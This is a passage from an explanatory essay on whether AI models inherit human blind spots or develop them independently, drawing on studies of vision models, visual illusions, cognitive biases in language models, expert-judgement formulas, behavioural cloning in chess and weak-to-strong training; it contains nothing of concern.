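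This is consistent with the AligNet results, because grouping a lizard with other animals is a different skill from judging how annoying a blurry photograph looks. A good classifier should ignore many distortions that people can plainly see, since a noisy picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog. When Muttenthaler and colleagues tested AligNet's student models on small distorted patches of images, their results changed only slightly, and one model got worse on part of the test.

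The training objective matters as well. A discriminative model learns which label goes with an image, and a generative model learns which images are likely to occur. Generative models have looked more human-like in some comparisons, but they usually also differed in size, design and training data, and blurring the input can reproduce part of their advantage. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, varied only the objective. They used a type of network that can learn both tasks at once, because the probability of an image *x* with a label *y* splits into two parts:

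log p(*x*, *y*) = log p(*y* | *x*) + log p(*x*)

The first part is discriminative and the second is generative. A setting called α determined the balance between them, from 0 (purely discriminative) to 1 (purely generative). The researchers trained networks across this range and compared them with people on six benchmarks.

The most human-like network always had an intermediate value of α. The best value was about 0.3 for relying on the same parts of an image as people, about 0.8 for matching how people's answers divide on ambiguous images, and mostly 0.5 to 0.6 for the other measures. Purely discriminative training lets a network use local texture whenever texture predicts the label. Generative training also pushes it to represent how the whole image fits together, including the object's shape.

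Part of this result was to be expected, because a purely generative network never learns the categories and so can hardly classify like a person. Judgements of gloss provide stronger evidence, because they depend less on object labels. An earlier comparison had found that a generative model predicted people's gloss judgements better than a discriminative one. Chang Ortega and colleagues used the same architecture for both kinds of training and found that purely discriminative training did better than purely generative training, and that a mixture did better than either. No single mixture was best for human-likeness in general, so a designer would still have to choose which human behaviour to match.

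### Why very unhuman models can also learn quickly

In 2023, Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths argued that the relation between a model's alignment with humans and its few-shot learning performance should be U-shaped. Models with very high or very low alignment should learn well from a few examples, and models in between should do worst.

A simplified version of the idea uses questions with two possible answers, such as whether a wolf is more like a dog or more like a fox. Suppose a model's representation gives the human answer a fraction *p* of the time. The information it still needs per question, in bits, is

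H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The model needs no more information at *p* = 1, and almost none at *p* = 0, where it is always wrong and only has to learn to reverse its answers. It needs a full bit at *p* = 0.5, because its representation does not help predict the human answer. At both 0.9 and 0.1, it needs about 0.47 bits.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models and found that those with high or low alignment with people learned better from few examples than those in between. Highly aligned models were also more robust to unfamiliar images. The researchers concluded that alignment with people is often sufficient for learning well from little data, but not necessary.

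This complicates any attempt to improve a model by making it more human-like, because a model that starts on the left side of the U could get worse before it gets better. The effect also depends on whether people define the categories. If people decided which animals count as terriers, a model that groups animals as people do has an advantage in learning the word. But when the label records the result of a biopsy, grouping X-rays as radiologists do could help or hurt, depending on whether radiologists notice the features that predict the result.

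### Testing for inherited blind spots

Most of these experiments measured improvement on tasks that people do well, such as naming objects, counting them or recognising a familiar animal in an unusual photograph. Even ImageNet-A favours people, since it consists of images that models tend to get wrong and people handle better. A model could improve on all of these tasks and still acquire a human blind spot. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is "full of flaws" and leave how to avoid copying them to future work. Chang Ortega and colleagues give a similar warning. Their mixed networks did share more errors with people on distorted images than the networks at either extreme, but those were mistakes about pictures seen at a glance.

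Similarity judgements can transmit a blind spot to a model even though they have no correct answer in the way that a diagnosis does. Suppose radiologists see three chest X-rays: one is clear, one has a nodule behind the collarbone, and one shows an enlarged heart. If they all overlook the nodule, they will pick the enlarged heart as the odd one out. Training on that answer then moves the clear X-ray and the one with the nodule closer together in the model's representations. Keeping only triplets with unanimous answers, as NIGHTS does, would remove errors that only some radiologists make, but it would keep this one because they all make it.

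A direct test would need X-rays labelled using outcomes such as biopsies or later scans. Researchers would divide the nodules into those that most radiologists find in normal reading time and those that most miss. They would compare three versions of one model: the original, one fine-tuned on radiologists' similarity judgements, and one fine-tuned on the same triplets with answers from a model that had learned nothing from radiologists. The third version is needed because results with AligNet's unaligned teacher showed how much extra training can achieve without human data.

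For each version, the researchers would freeze the representation, train the same simple classifier on outcome labels, and set it to give the same rate of false alarms. The results might look like these invented figures, in which one nodule in ten is in the blind spot:

| Version of the model | Ordinary nodules found | Blind-spot nodules found | All nodules found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 50% | 77% |
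| Fine-tuned on non-human answers | 84% | 54% | 81% |
| Fine-tuned on radiologists' judgements | 88% | 35% | 83% |

The version trained on radiologists' judgements has the best overall score, so an ordinary benchmark would show an improvement. Only the separate column shows that it has become much worse at finding the nodules that radiologists also miss. To confirm the cause, researchers could repeat the fine-tuning at several strengths and see whether this decline grows as the model agrees more with the radiologists.

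They could also train a second classifier on the radiologists' own labels. If only that classifier misses the nodules, the representation still contains the information and the problem is in the labels, so better labels could recover the nodules. If both classifiers miss them, the similarity training has probably made the images too hard to tell apart, and the model itself would need retraining.

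## Which shared blind spots are copied and which arise on their own

In the invented figures above, the original model missed half of the nodules that radiologists tend to miss, before anyone trained it on their similarity judgements. Real models could easily behave this way, because copying is only one of three ways a model can share a human mistake.

When a model and people make the same mistake, the model may have learned it from people's labels, from similarity judgements like those behind AligNet, or from text people wrote. Or both may have learned it separately from the same patterns in the world. If nearly every faint shadow behind the collarbone is overlapping bone, a radiologist and a model trained only on biopsy results will both learn to discount such shadows, and both will miss the rare one that is a tumour. A third possibility is that both face the same limit on information or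 computation, such as the poor view X-rays give of the area behind the collarbone.

### A best guess that produces illusions

Motion illusions show how regularities in the world can lead to errors in perception. A faint pattern appears to move more slowly than a high-contrast one, which may be why drivers speed up in fog. A thin, faint rhombus moving horizontally appears to move diagonally, while a fat one appears to move in its true direction.

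Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, explained both effects with one model. Its observer takes noisy measurements of movement and combines them with a prior, which is the probability it gives to each velocity before it looks. The prior favours slow movement. For movement along a line, with bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise and a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, the best estimate is

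estimate = measured velocity × σₚ² / (σₚ² + σ²)

Here σₚ is the spread of velocities in the world and σ is the spread of the noise, which doubles when contrast halves. Suppose σₚ is 5 degrees per second and an object moves right at 10 degrees per second.

| Contrast | Noise (σ) | Weight on the measurement | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2.5 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Half | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Quarter | 10 | 0.2 | 2 |

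At quarter contrast, the prior outweighs the measurement by four to one, and the object seems to move very slowly. Even so, the observer's average squared error over all the objects in this imaginary world is 20, compared with 100 for an observer who uses the measurement alone. The prior makes estimates worse only for objects faster than about 12 degrees per second, which are 1.4% of the total.

The rhombus works in a similar way. A straight edge reveals only the part of its movement at right angles to it. The edges of a thin rhombus are nearly parallel, so when they are faint, many velocities fit the measurements about equally well. The prior favours the slow ones, which are diagonal.

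Weiss and colleagues assumed the preference for slow movement without direct measurements to support it. Rideaux and Welchman tested the assumption in *But Still It Moves* (2020) with MotionNet, a small neural network they trained to report the velocity of moving photographs. Their training set contained equal numbers of clips at each of eight speeds, so the network had no excess of slow movement to learn from. It still underestimated the speed of faint patterns and misjudged the faint, thin rhombus as people do.

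Rideaux and Welchman traced the effect to a different regularity. Neighbouring points in a photograph tend to have similar brightness, so brightness varies less over a slow clip than over a fast one. High contrast across a clip is therefore weak evidence that the clip is fast. When they reversed this relationship in the training clips, the network judged faint patterns to be faster. Networks trained mostly on slow clips and networks trained mostly on fast ones both kept the usual illusion, in which faint patterns seem slower.

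The researchers also tested eight people. To make speed harder to judge without lowering contrast, they varied the patterns' speed during the display. If people relied on a general preference for slow movement, the patterns should have looked slower. People's judgements became less consistent but didn't clearly shift towards slow speeds. The sample was small, and a pattern with varying speed may not be equivalent to a noisy measurement, so the result doesn't settle which regularity human vision relies on. That matters less for the origin of shared errors than the fact that MotionNet developed the illusions even though it learned from true velocities.

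### Earlier networks with human-like illusions

Other networks had already shown illusions that nobody taught them. In *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018) trained a network called PredNet to predict the next frame of a video, using about five hours of film from cameras that visitors to Disney World wore on their caps. They then gave it the "rotating snakes", a still picture whose rings seem to turn. After about 400,000 frames of training, the rings in PredNet's predicted frames turned in the direction that people see. The rings hardly moved when they gave the network a similar picture that people see as still.

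In *Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions* (2018), Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues found human-like responses to illusions in networks trained to remove noise, sharpen blurred images or correct for the colour of the lighting. They believe the illusions are a by-product of learning those tasks. The resemblance to human responses varied with the network's design and the size of the pattern. A follow-up, *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), cautions that the networks' responses might differ significantly from people's.

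People are also better at telling apart lines near vertical or horizontal, the most common orientations in natural scenes. *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning* reports a similar pattern in networks trained to classify photographs. MotionNet also favored vertical and horizontal movement, and Rideaux and Welchman switched this preference to diagonal movement by rotating the training photographs 45 degrees.

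None of these networks learned from reports of how the figures look to people, so at least some illusions can arise without copying. But the researchers mostly tried figures already known to fool people, so a network could have many illusions of its own that nobody has looked for.

### Vision-language models and famous figures

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are harder to interpret. Their training data include famous illusions and explanations of them, so a model may report that one line looks longer only because it has learned that people say so.

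Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, showed models pictures that resemble ten well-known illusions but contain no trick. One shows two arrows whose shafts really do differ in length, and another shows an ordinary duck in place of the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, the leading models he tested, treated most of these pictures as illusions, and nearly all of them when the prompt called the picture a visual illusion. People have no trouble with these pictures, so the models' apparently human answers to the real illusions probably came from recognising the figures.

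In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with familiar objects. They added a fifth leg to a puma and a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and made similar changes to flags, chessboards and other images. Five models from 2025 answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. On the altered images, only 17% of their answers were correct, and 76% matched the familiar version. On animals with an extra leg, 2% were correct.

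This resembles the slow-movement illusion in that prior knowledge overrides what is in front of the observer, but here the signal was strong. A simple classifier that read the output of the models' vision components could count the legs with 95% accuracy, so the information was lost later, probably in the language part of the model. Almost every photograph of a puma shows four legs, so a model trained on such photographs is seldom penalised for not counting. People under time pressure scored between about 45% and 96% on the benchmark, so the blind spot is mostly the models' own.

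*Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) is the most careful attempt to separate what a model sees in the picture from what it already knows about the illusion. Watanabe, who also led the PredNet study, drew new versions of 25 illusions, each in three forms: the normal figure, a figure with the misleading parts reversed, and a control without them. He then questioned two current models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, with extended thinking on and off.

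When asked which line is actually longer, or the equivalent for other figures, the models gave the illusory answer in only 0.4% to 13% of cases. When asked which line looks longer, they usually gave the illusory answer, and did so in 71% to 89% of cases even after the prompt had stated the truth. Some of these answers depended on the picture. When Sonnet with thinking picked a side after being told the truth, it picked the illusory side 85% of the time on average. That average includes reversed figures, in which the illusory side switches. By Watanabe's criteria, the image produced an effect in 16 of the 25 illusions.

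Other shared blind spots arose because the models recognised the picture. In the Kanizsa triangle, notched discs make people see a triangle that has no outline. When the notches face outwards, there is no triangle to see, but the models still reported one at least 90% of the time. They also reported movement in at least 92% of their answers about a control version of the rotating snakes, although PredNet had predicted almost no movement in control pictures of this kind.

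"The top line looks longer" may not be a mistake, since the question could be taken to ask what people see. Watanabe can't tell whether the models have something like the illusion or have learned how people describe it. The models could also have correctly answered "same" to the factual question because they recognised the figure. Watanabe checked that they could detect real differences, but only in control images without the misleading parts. Vo and colleagues tested older models on illusions that contained real differences, and those models were right on just 24% of the images because they usually gave the textbook answer. Watanabe's models might do better on such images.

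### Cognitive biases in language models

People also make systematic errors of judgement. One is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. "All mammals breathe air; whales breathe air; so whales are mammals" can seem valid because its conclusion is believable, but the same reasoning would show that lizards are mammals. Another is the framing effect, which can make a treatment more attractive when it is described as having a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% death rate.

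Language models show many of these biases, and copying is the obvious explanation because they learn from human writing. The two main stages of their training are pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, and fine-tuning, in which it learns from a smaller set of instructions paired with good responses. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) swapped the fine-tuning data of two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, to test which stage causes the biases. They trained each combination three times and measured 32 biases.

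Each bias score compares a model's answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to one designed to trigger the bias. For anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts a judgement towards it, the neutral prompt asks what share of a budget to allocate. The other prompt first asks whether the share should be more than 74%. If the model then allocates more than it did for the neutral prompt, its score is positive.

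Models with the same pretraining had more similar bias profiles than models with the same fine-tuning data. Grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for fine-tuning data and 0.014 for random groups, on a scale where 0 means the groups overlap and 1 means they are tight and well separated. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

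Pretraining is the better predictor, but 0.104 is still a loose grouping. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, and the swap can't separate the effect of that difference from the effect of their pretraining text. Both models are small by today's standards. Fine-tuning also matters more than the headline result suggests. Before fine-tuning, the two models' scores on two measures of belief bias were all between −0.03 and 0.04. Afterwards, they ranged from −0.32 to 0.53. On one of those measures, most models' bias after the swap was still in the direction typical of their pretrained base. Pretraining may therefore help determine a bias's direction, while fine-tuning brings it out.

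A bias that comes entirely from pretraining may still not be a copied mistake. Pretraining text contains human errors, but it also contains regularities that make some biased habits useful. Anchoring can help because a number in a question often hints at the sensible range. Belief bias can help because an argument with a false conclusion always has a false premise or a faulty step, so it is reasonable to distrust the argument, although the false conclusion doesn't show which is at fault. A model could learn either bias from people who reason badly or from the many cases in which the shortcut works. Researchers would have to change the pretraining text to find out which.

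### Errors that save time and effort

Some human errors make sense given human limits. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, names three. People have less than a million hours to learn, a single brain to compute with, and no way to copy what they know directly into another person's head. They therefore need strong prior assumptions to learn from little data, shortcuts to save computation, and language and teaching to pass on what they learn.

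The standard account of rationality asks only whether a person picks the best action. Griffiths uses a framework called rational metareasoning, which also counts the cost of working out what to do. A person should choose the computation *c* that maximises

expected value of the best action after *c* − cost of *c*

Suppose a second look behind the collarbone takes a radiologist one minute and reveals an overlooked nodule in one X-ray out of 500. Finding each extra nodule then takes 500 minutes. If the radiologist could find one every 200 minutes by reading new X-rays instead, skipping the second look finds more nodules in a working day but leaves a blind spot. This reason for skipping it doesn't apply to software that can take the second look in a fraction of a second without delaying any other patient.

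Griffiths expects machines to resemble people where they face the same constraints. A space probe might face them, because it has little power and a slow connection to Earth. Most machines are less constrained, because they can use more data, add processors and copy exactly what another machine has learned. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on more words than a person could speak in 5,000 years without pausing.

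By this argument, machines are less likely to develop human errors on their own, but they can still copy them. Chess programs trained to predict human moves learn human biases, even though a computer could search much further ahead than a person. Models also have limits of their own, such as the resolution of their input. Wolff and colleagues' blurring experiment is consistent with Griffiths's argument, since giving a model a human limit made its mistakes more like those of humans.

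Limits and priors also interact. In the formula for judging speed, a better sensor makes σ smaller, so the illusion fades even if the prior stays the same. A machine can share people's assumptions about the world and still avoid their illusions if it gets clearer measurements.

### Finding the source of an error

If a model copied an error from human labels, retraining it on the same images with measured labels should remove the error. MotionNet can't have copied its errors from human labels, because its labels were true velocities.

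If a network's error reflects a regularity in its training data, changing that regularity should change the error. Reversing the link between speed and contrast changed MotionNet's speed illusion, and rotating the photographs changed its preferred directions. Because the researchers predicted which way each error would shift, these results are stronger evidence than a resemblance between a network's illusions and ours.

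If the cause is a limit, more time, a clearer image or better tools should help. Vo and colleagues found mixed evidence for this. On a subset of their questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as models reasoned for longer, but fell again with the longest reasoning. When o4-mini used tools to crop and enlarge images, its accuracy kept rising with time, but it used them on only 30% of the questions, so access to tools raised its overall score by just two percentage points. These comparisons are also hard to interpret because models may spend more time on harder questions. Removing the backgrounds helped much more, raising average accuracy from 17% to 38%. This removes context that suggests the familiar answer, so the improvement points to an overused prior more than to a shortage of computation.

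An error can remain after one of these changes removes a real cause of it, because another cause may be enough to produce it. Suppose a model misses 60% of the nodules behind the collarbone, both because radiologists labelled those images "clear" and because the X-rays show little there. Using labels from biopsies might reduce the misses only to 50%, since the nodules would still be hard to see. Using sharper images with the old labels might also reduce them only to 50%, since the model would still be trained to label those images clear. Making both changes might reduce them to 10%. A researcher who tried only one change at a time would wrongly conclude that neither the labels nor the images mattered much.

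## Why imitation removes individual errors but keeps shared ones

Developers control human labels more directly than any other possible source of shared error. But a model copies some things in its labels better than others, and psychologists found decades ago that an imitation of a person's judgments can be more accurate than the judgments themselves.

### Formulas that beat the experts they copy

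Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists, who had each used 11 personality-test scores per patient to rate how likely 861 psychiatric patients were to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, he fitted a formula that predicted the ratings from a weighted sum of the scores. He did not use the patients' diagnoses to fit the formulas, yet 86% of the formulas matched the diagnoses better than the psychologists whose ratings they predicted. When he fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% still did better.

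Goldberg explains that a tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same profile differently on different days, while a formula always gives it the same rating. Fitting the formula to the psychologist's ratings averages out these individual errors.

The lens model equation, which psychologists use to break down the accuracy of a judge, shows what the formula gains and what it keeps:

r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

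The table defines the terms and gives Goldberg's values. The "cues" are the information the judge has, here the 11 scores.

| Term | Meaning | Typical psychologist | Average of all 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r_a | Correlation between the judgements and the truth | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| R_e | How well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the truth | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| R_s | How well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judgements (consistency) | 0.77 | 0.89 |
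| G | Correlation between those two weighted sums (matching) | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| C | Correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| G × R_e | Accuracy of the formula that copies the judge | 0.31 | 0.33 |

A formula is perfectly consistent, so R_s becomes 1, the second half of the equation disappears, and the accuracy is G × R_e. For the typical psychologist, this raises the correlation from 0.28 to 0.31. But G stays the same. If a psychologist gives one score too much weight with every patient, so does the formula. With the best possible weights, the correlation would have been 0.46, so the wrong weights reduced accuracy far more than the inconsistency did.

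The last column shows the results of combining 29 people's judgements. Averaging raised consistency from 0.77 to 0.89 but matching only from 0.68 to 0.72, which suggests that the psychologists shared much of their misweighting. Fitting a formula to the average then gained nothing, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the individual errors. Goldberg quotes a 1965 book by Cronbach and Gleser, who predicted that if judges have common misconceptions about a piece of information, a simulation of them will misuse it too.

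In 1971, Robyn Dawes reported that a formula also beat a university admissions committee. Eight years later, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, he asked whether such formulas succeed because they capture the judges' expertise. He and a colleague compared them with formulas whose weights they picked at random, except that each cue counted in the right direction. The figures are correlations with the truth.

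| Prediction | Judges | Formulas that copy judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values of ellipses in an experiment | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

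In every row, the copies beat the judges and equal weights beat both. The judges' knowledge of whether each cue made the outcome more or less likely was useful, but their weights added little. The admissions committee's weights, in the fourth row, did worse than random ones, though this is weak evidence because Dawes had comparable committee ratings for only 23 of the 111 students. *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) found that random weights also beat experts' hiring judgements in three datasets, as long as the same weights applied to every candidate.

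Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, gathered 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers. On average, judges' answers correlated 0.55 with the truth, and formulas that copied the judges would have reached 0.64. Consistency averaged 0.80 and matching 0.81. These averages come from a working paper, and the published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers a slightly different set of 249 tasks from 86 papers. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, found a larger advantage for the formulas after correcting for measurement error and other flaws in the original studies.

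Copying a judge can also lose useful information. In the working paper, C averaged 0.17 in tasks with expert judges and 0.03 in tasks with novices, so experts seem to use information that a weighted sum leaves out. Karelaia and Hogarth found that replacing judges with formulas helped less when the judges had more expertise.

### When a clone can beat all its teachers

A weighted sum is too simple to reproduce a careless mistake. A large neural network can learn how often people make each mistake, so behavioural cloning with one does not remove errors in the same way. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out in *Transcendence* when a clone can still outperform every person it learned from.

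Suppose there are *k* experts, and expert *i* chooses action *y* in situation *x* with probability f_i(*y* | *x*). If every expert is equally likely to have supplied the example for any situation, a perfectly trained clone learns their average:

f̄(*y* | *x*) = [f_1(*y* | *x*) + … + f_k(*y* | *x*)] / *k*

A clone that samples from this average chooses each action as often as the experts do, as if it picked an expert at random for each decision and did what that expert would do. Its expected score is therefore the average of the experts' scores, which can't exceed the best expert's score even with more data or a bigger network.

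The result changes if the clone favours common choices. Language models and similar systems control this with a setting called temperature, written τ, which usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, but near 0 the model almost always takes the most probable action. This is in effect a plurality vote among the experts, in which the action with the most support wins even without a majority. The vote can beat the best expert if the experts make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also proved that one expert is enough if that expert's mistakes are random, which is close to Goldberg's explanation for his formulas.

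The researchers tested the theory with chess. They trained small networks on online games written out as lists of moves, without showing them a board or telling them the rules. One network learned from players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths.

At a temperature of 0.001, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of about 1500, although another passage in the paper puts the first nearer 1450. For the network capped at 1000, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This uneven gain fits a familiar pattern in amateur chess, where a player makes reasonable moves and then blunders. If different players blunder in different ways, a vote removes the blunders. Zhang and colleagues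 add that this is not evidence that a clone can find solutions no human expert could devise.

The network capped at 1500 did not surpass its players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player is not just a 2000-rated player with random mistakes added. They found that moves varied less in the datasets with higher caps, but they could measure this only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middle game. Low variety is also ambiguous, because players may agree on a good move or a bad one. Another possible explanation is that a small network that has to work out the position from a list of moves can't play much better than 1500.

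### How a vote makes a blind spot worse

A vote can raise the overall score while making a blind spot worse. Suppose that in 80% of chess positions, 60% of players find the right move and the rest split evenly between four wrong ones. In the other 20%, only 30% find the right move and 70% choose the same tempting mistake. A clone that has learned these proportions perfectly gets the following results:

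| Temperature | Right in ordinary positions | Right in blind-spot positions | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (samples as people choose) | 60% | 30% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 16% | 75% |
| Near 0 (takes the most common move) | 100% | 0% | 80% |

The overall score is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54 in the first row and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80 in the last. Lowering the temperature raises the chance of making the shared mistake from 70% to 100%.

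An average score would not reveal this. A player who was average in ordinary positions but found every right move in blind-spot positions would score only 68%, so the clone would rank above the one player who could correct it. With these proportions, voting would lower the overall score only if blind-spot positions made up more than 57% of the total. In a real game, an opponent who knew about the weakness could also steer towards those positions.

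The network is the same in all three rows. It still gives the right move a probability of 30%, and only the rule for choosing a move discards it. If the clone sampled ten moves independently in a blind-spot position, at least one would be right 97% of the time. That would help if a stronger program, or a person with more time, could recognise the right move among them.

### Three routes past the experts

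*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes voting as one of three ways a model can outperform the experts it learns from. The researchers invented a world of people and places, created simulated experts who each knew part of it, and trained language models on paragraphs the experts wrote.

They call the voting route skill denoising, and it requires errors to be uncorrelated. In one experiment, each of 100 experts had as few as 20% of the facts right and held random false beliefs about the rest. A model that gave its most likely answer was right more than 80% of the time, while one that sampled its answers did about as well as a single expert. The true answer could win with little support because the false beliefs were spread across many different answers.

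Skill selection requires experts to write mostly about what they know. For two experts *a* and *b*, the condition is

average of [(r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b)] > 0

where r_a and r_b are their expected scores on a question, and g_a and g_b are their shares of the training answers to it. Suppose one doctor is right about 90% of chest X-rays and 50% of bone X-rays, and another has the opposite record. Each averages 70% if half the cases are of each kind. If each labels only the images they are good at, a clone reaches 90% on both, even if it samples. The earlier proof that a sampling clone can't win doesn't apply, because it assumed that every expert was equally likely to label every case.

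Selection can correct a mistake that most experts make. Suppose three radiologists out of ten recognise nodules behind the collarbone. If all ten label the same number of these X-rays, 30% of the labels are right and a vote gives the wrong answer. If the three who recognise the nodules each label four times as many X-rays as each of the others, 12 of every 19 labels are right and a vote gives the right answer. In Abreu and colleagues' experiments, models became almost perfectly accurate even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they kept to their subjects. But the false beliefs again seem to have been random substitutions, so the experiments don't clearly test what happens when many experts share the same misconception.

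When a dataset records who made each choice, a learner can also try to judge whose choices to trust. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) estimates each person's skill in each kind of situation while training the clone. The method beat its competitors in 21 of 23 settings, including robot control and chess endgames. However, it assumes that people without skill act at random, so when 70% of people make the same mistake, it could treat them as the skilled ones. It might still identify the other 30% as more reliable if they also did better in related situations where people made different mistakes.

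The third route, skill generalisation, produces answers that none of the experts knew. One expert may know who founded a company and another where that founder was born, so a model that learns both facts could work out the founder's birthplace when asked about the company. Skill generalisation requires facts that fit together and enough varied examples of combining them. It was the hardest route in the experiments. Models got 34% of such questions right when they answered directly, compared with 20% for a simple statistical shortcut, and over 60% when they first wrote out the intermediate step. If every expert had the same false belief about the founder, the model would probably repeat that mistake in its answer.

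### Learning from a weaker teacher

A student can also beat its teacher because it fails to learn some of the teacher's mistakes. Weak-to-strong training relies on this to teach a strong pretrained model a task using labels from a weaker one. The weaker model stands in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 came close to the performance of GPT-3.5 when the training also reinforced its own confident answers.

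In 2024, Moses Charikar, Chirag Pabbaraju and Kirankumar Shiragur worked out how large the gain should be when the answers are numbers. Let f* be the true answers, f_w the weak teacher's and f_s the strong student's, and let d be the average squared difference between two sets of answers. Then

d(f_s, f*) ≤ d(f_w, f*) − d(f_s, f_w)

The student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the misfit, which is Charikar and his colleagues' term for the disagreement between student and teacher. A larger misfit therefore guarantees a larger improvement over the teacher.

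The basic result assumes that training finds the closest match to the teacher among all the functions the student can represent, that these functions form a convex set (any blend of two of them is also in the set), and that the set includes the truth. The student is then the point in the set nearest to the teacher, and the truth is also in the set, so the triangle formed by teacher, student and truth has an angle of at least 90 degrees at the student. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from teacher to truth is at least the squared distance from teacher to student plus the squared distance from student to truth.

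Suppose a teacher rates how suspicious each X-ray looks from 0 to 10, and every X-ray with a nodule should get an 8. The teacher gives ordinary nodules a 6 or a 10 equally often, and nodules behind the collarbone a 1 or a 5 equally often. The student can learn only one score for each kind of nodule, so it learns the averages, 8 and 3.

| Nodules | Teacher's squared error | Disagreement | Student's squared error |
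|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Behind the collarbone | 29 | 4 | 25 |

The student improves by exactly the amount the inequality guarantees. It removes the teacher's inconsistency in both rows but keeps the five-point underestimate behind the collarbone because it can represent that mistake.

Disagreeing with its teacher does not by itself show that a student has improved. A student that could only answer 0 would disagree often and be worse, but it would violate the assumption that the student can represent the truth. Goldberg's formulas only partly satisfy that assumption, because they can represent only weighted sums of the scores, and the true diagnoses are not exactly a weighted sum. A psychologist's departures from the formula can therefore contain real knowledge, which C measures.

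In Charikar and his colleagues' tests on artificial data and molecular properties, the student's gain closely followed the misfit. In 2025, Mulgund and Pabbaraju extended the inequality to classification. When the student's possible functions do not form a convex set, their version applies to blends of several models and adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows. Their experiments also supported the relationship.

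These results may not transfer well to human teachers. The OpenAI researchers warned that future models may imitate human errors more easily than the models in their experiments imitated a small network's errors, because models learn so much about human behaviour from text. A student that reproduces a human mistake exactly has no misfit with the teacher on that mistake, so the inequality does not guarantee any improvement.

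### When the ceiling holds

In *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) write that without a reward or some other correcting signal, the quality of the demonstrations limits how well an imitator can perform. This claim is too strong if that limit means the skill of the best demonstrator, because two of the chess networks, trained without any reward, beat every player they imitated.

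A clone is certain not to beat its best expert only if it reproduces the average of its experts exactly, samples from that average, and learns from experts who are equally represented in every kind of case. If any of these conditions fails, the clone can do better than its best expert, though it may also do worse. A clone that takes the most common choice still will not beat the best expert if the experts all make the same mistakes.

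Imitation can't reliably correct errors that most labelers share, because the labels don't show whether the majority is right. Two worlds could have identical training data, in which 70% of the labels for a certain kind of X-ray are "clear" and 30% are "nodule", even though the majority is right in one world and the minority is right in the other. The same training produces the same clone in both worlds, so any answer it gives is wrong in one of them. Changing the temperature or adding more labels in the same proportions can't fix this.

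To do better in both worlds, the learner needs information that differs between them. This might come from the labellers' records on related cases, or from other knowledge that makes one answer more plausible. The most direct source is the result of acting on an answer. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis's method learns from an expert but also tries actions and receives rewards, and it relies less on the expert when its own experience suggests a better option. A chess program that learns by playing against itself gets a similar signal from wins and losses. For the X-rays, the signal would be the result of a biopsy or a later scan.

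## Predicting human moves and playing well in chess and Go

Chess and Go provide enormous amounts of training data on both the moves people played and the results of games. Researchers can therefore train similar networks on each and compare one that imitates people well with one that plays well.

### How Maia learns to play at a given rating

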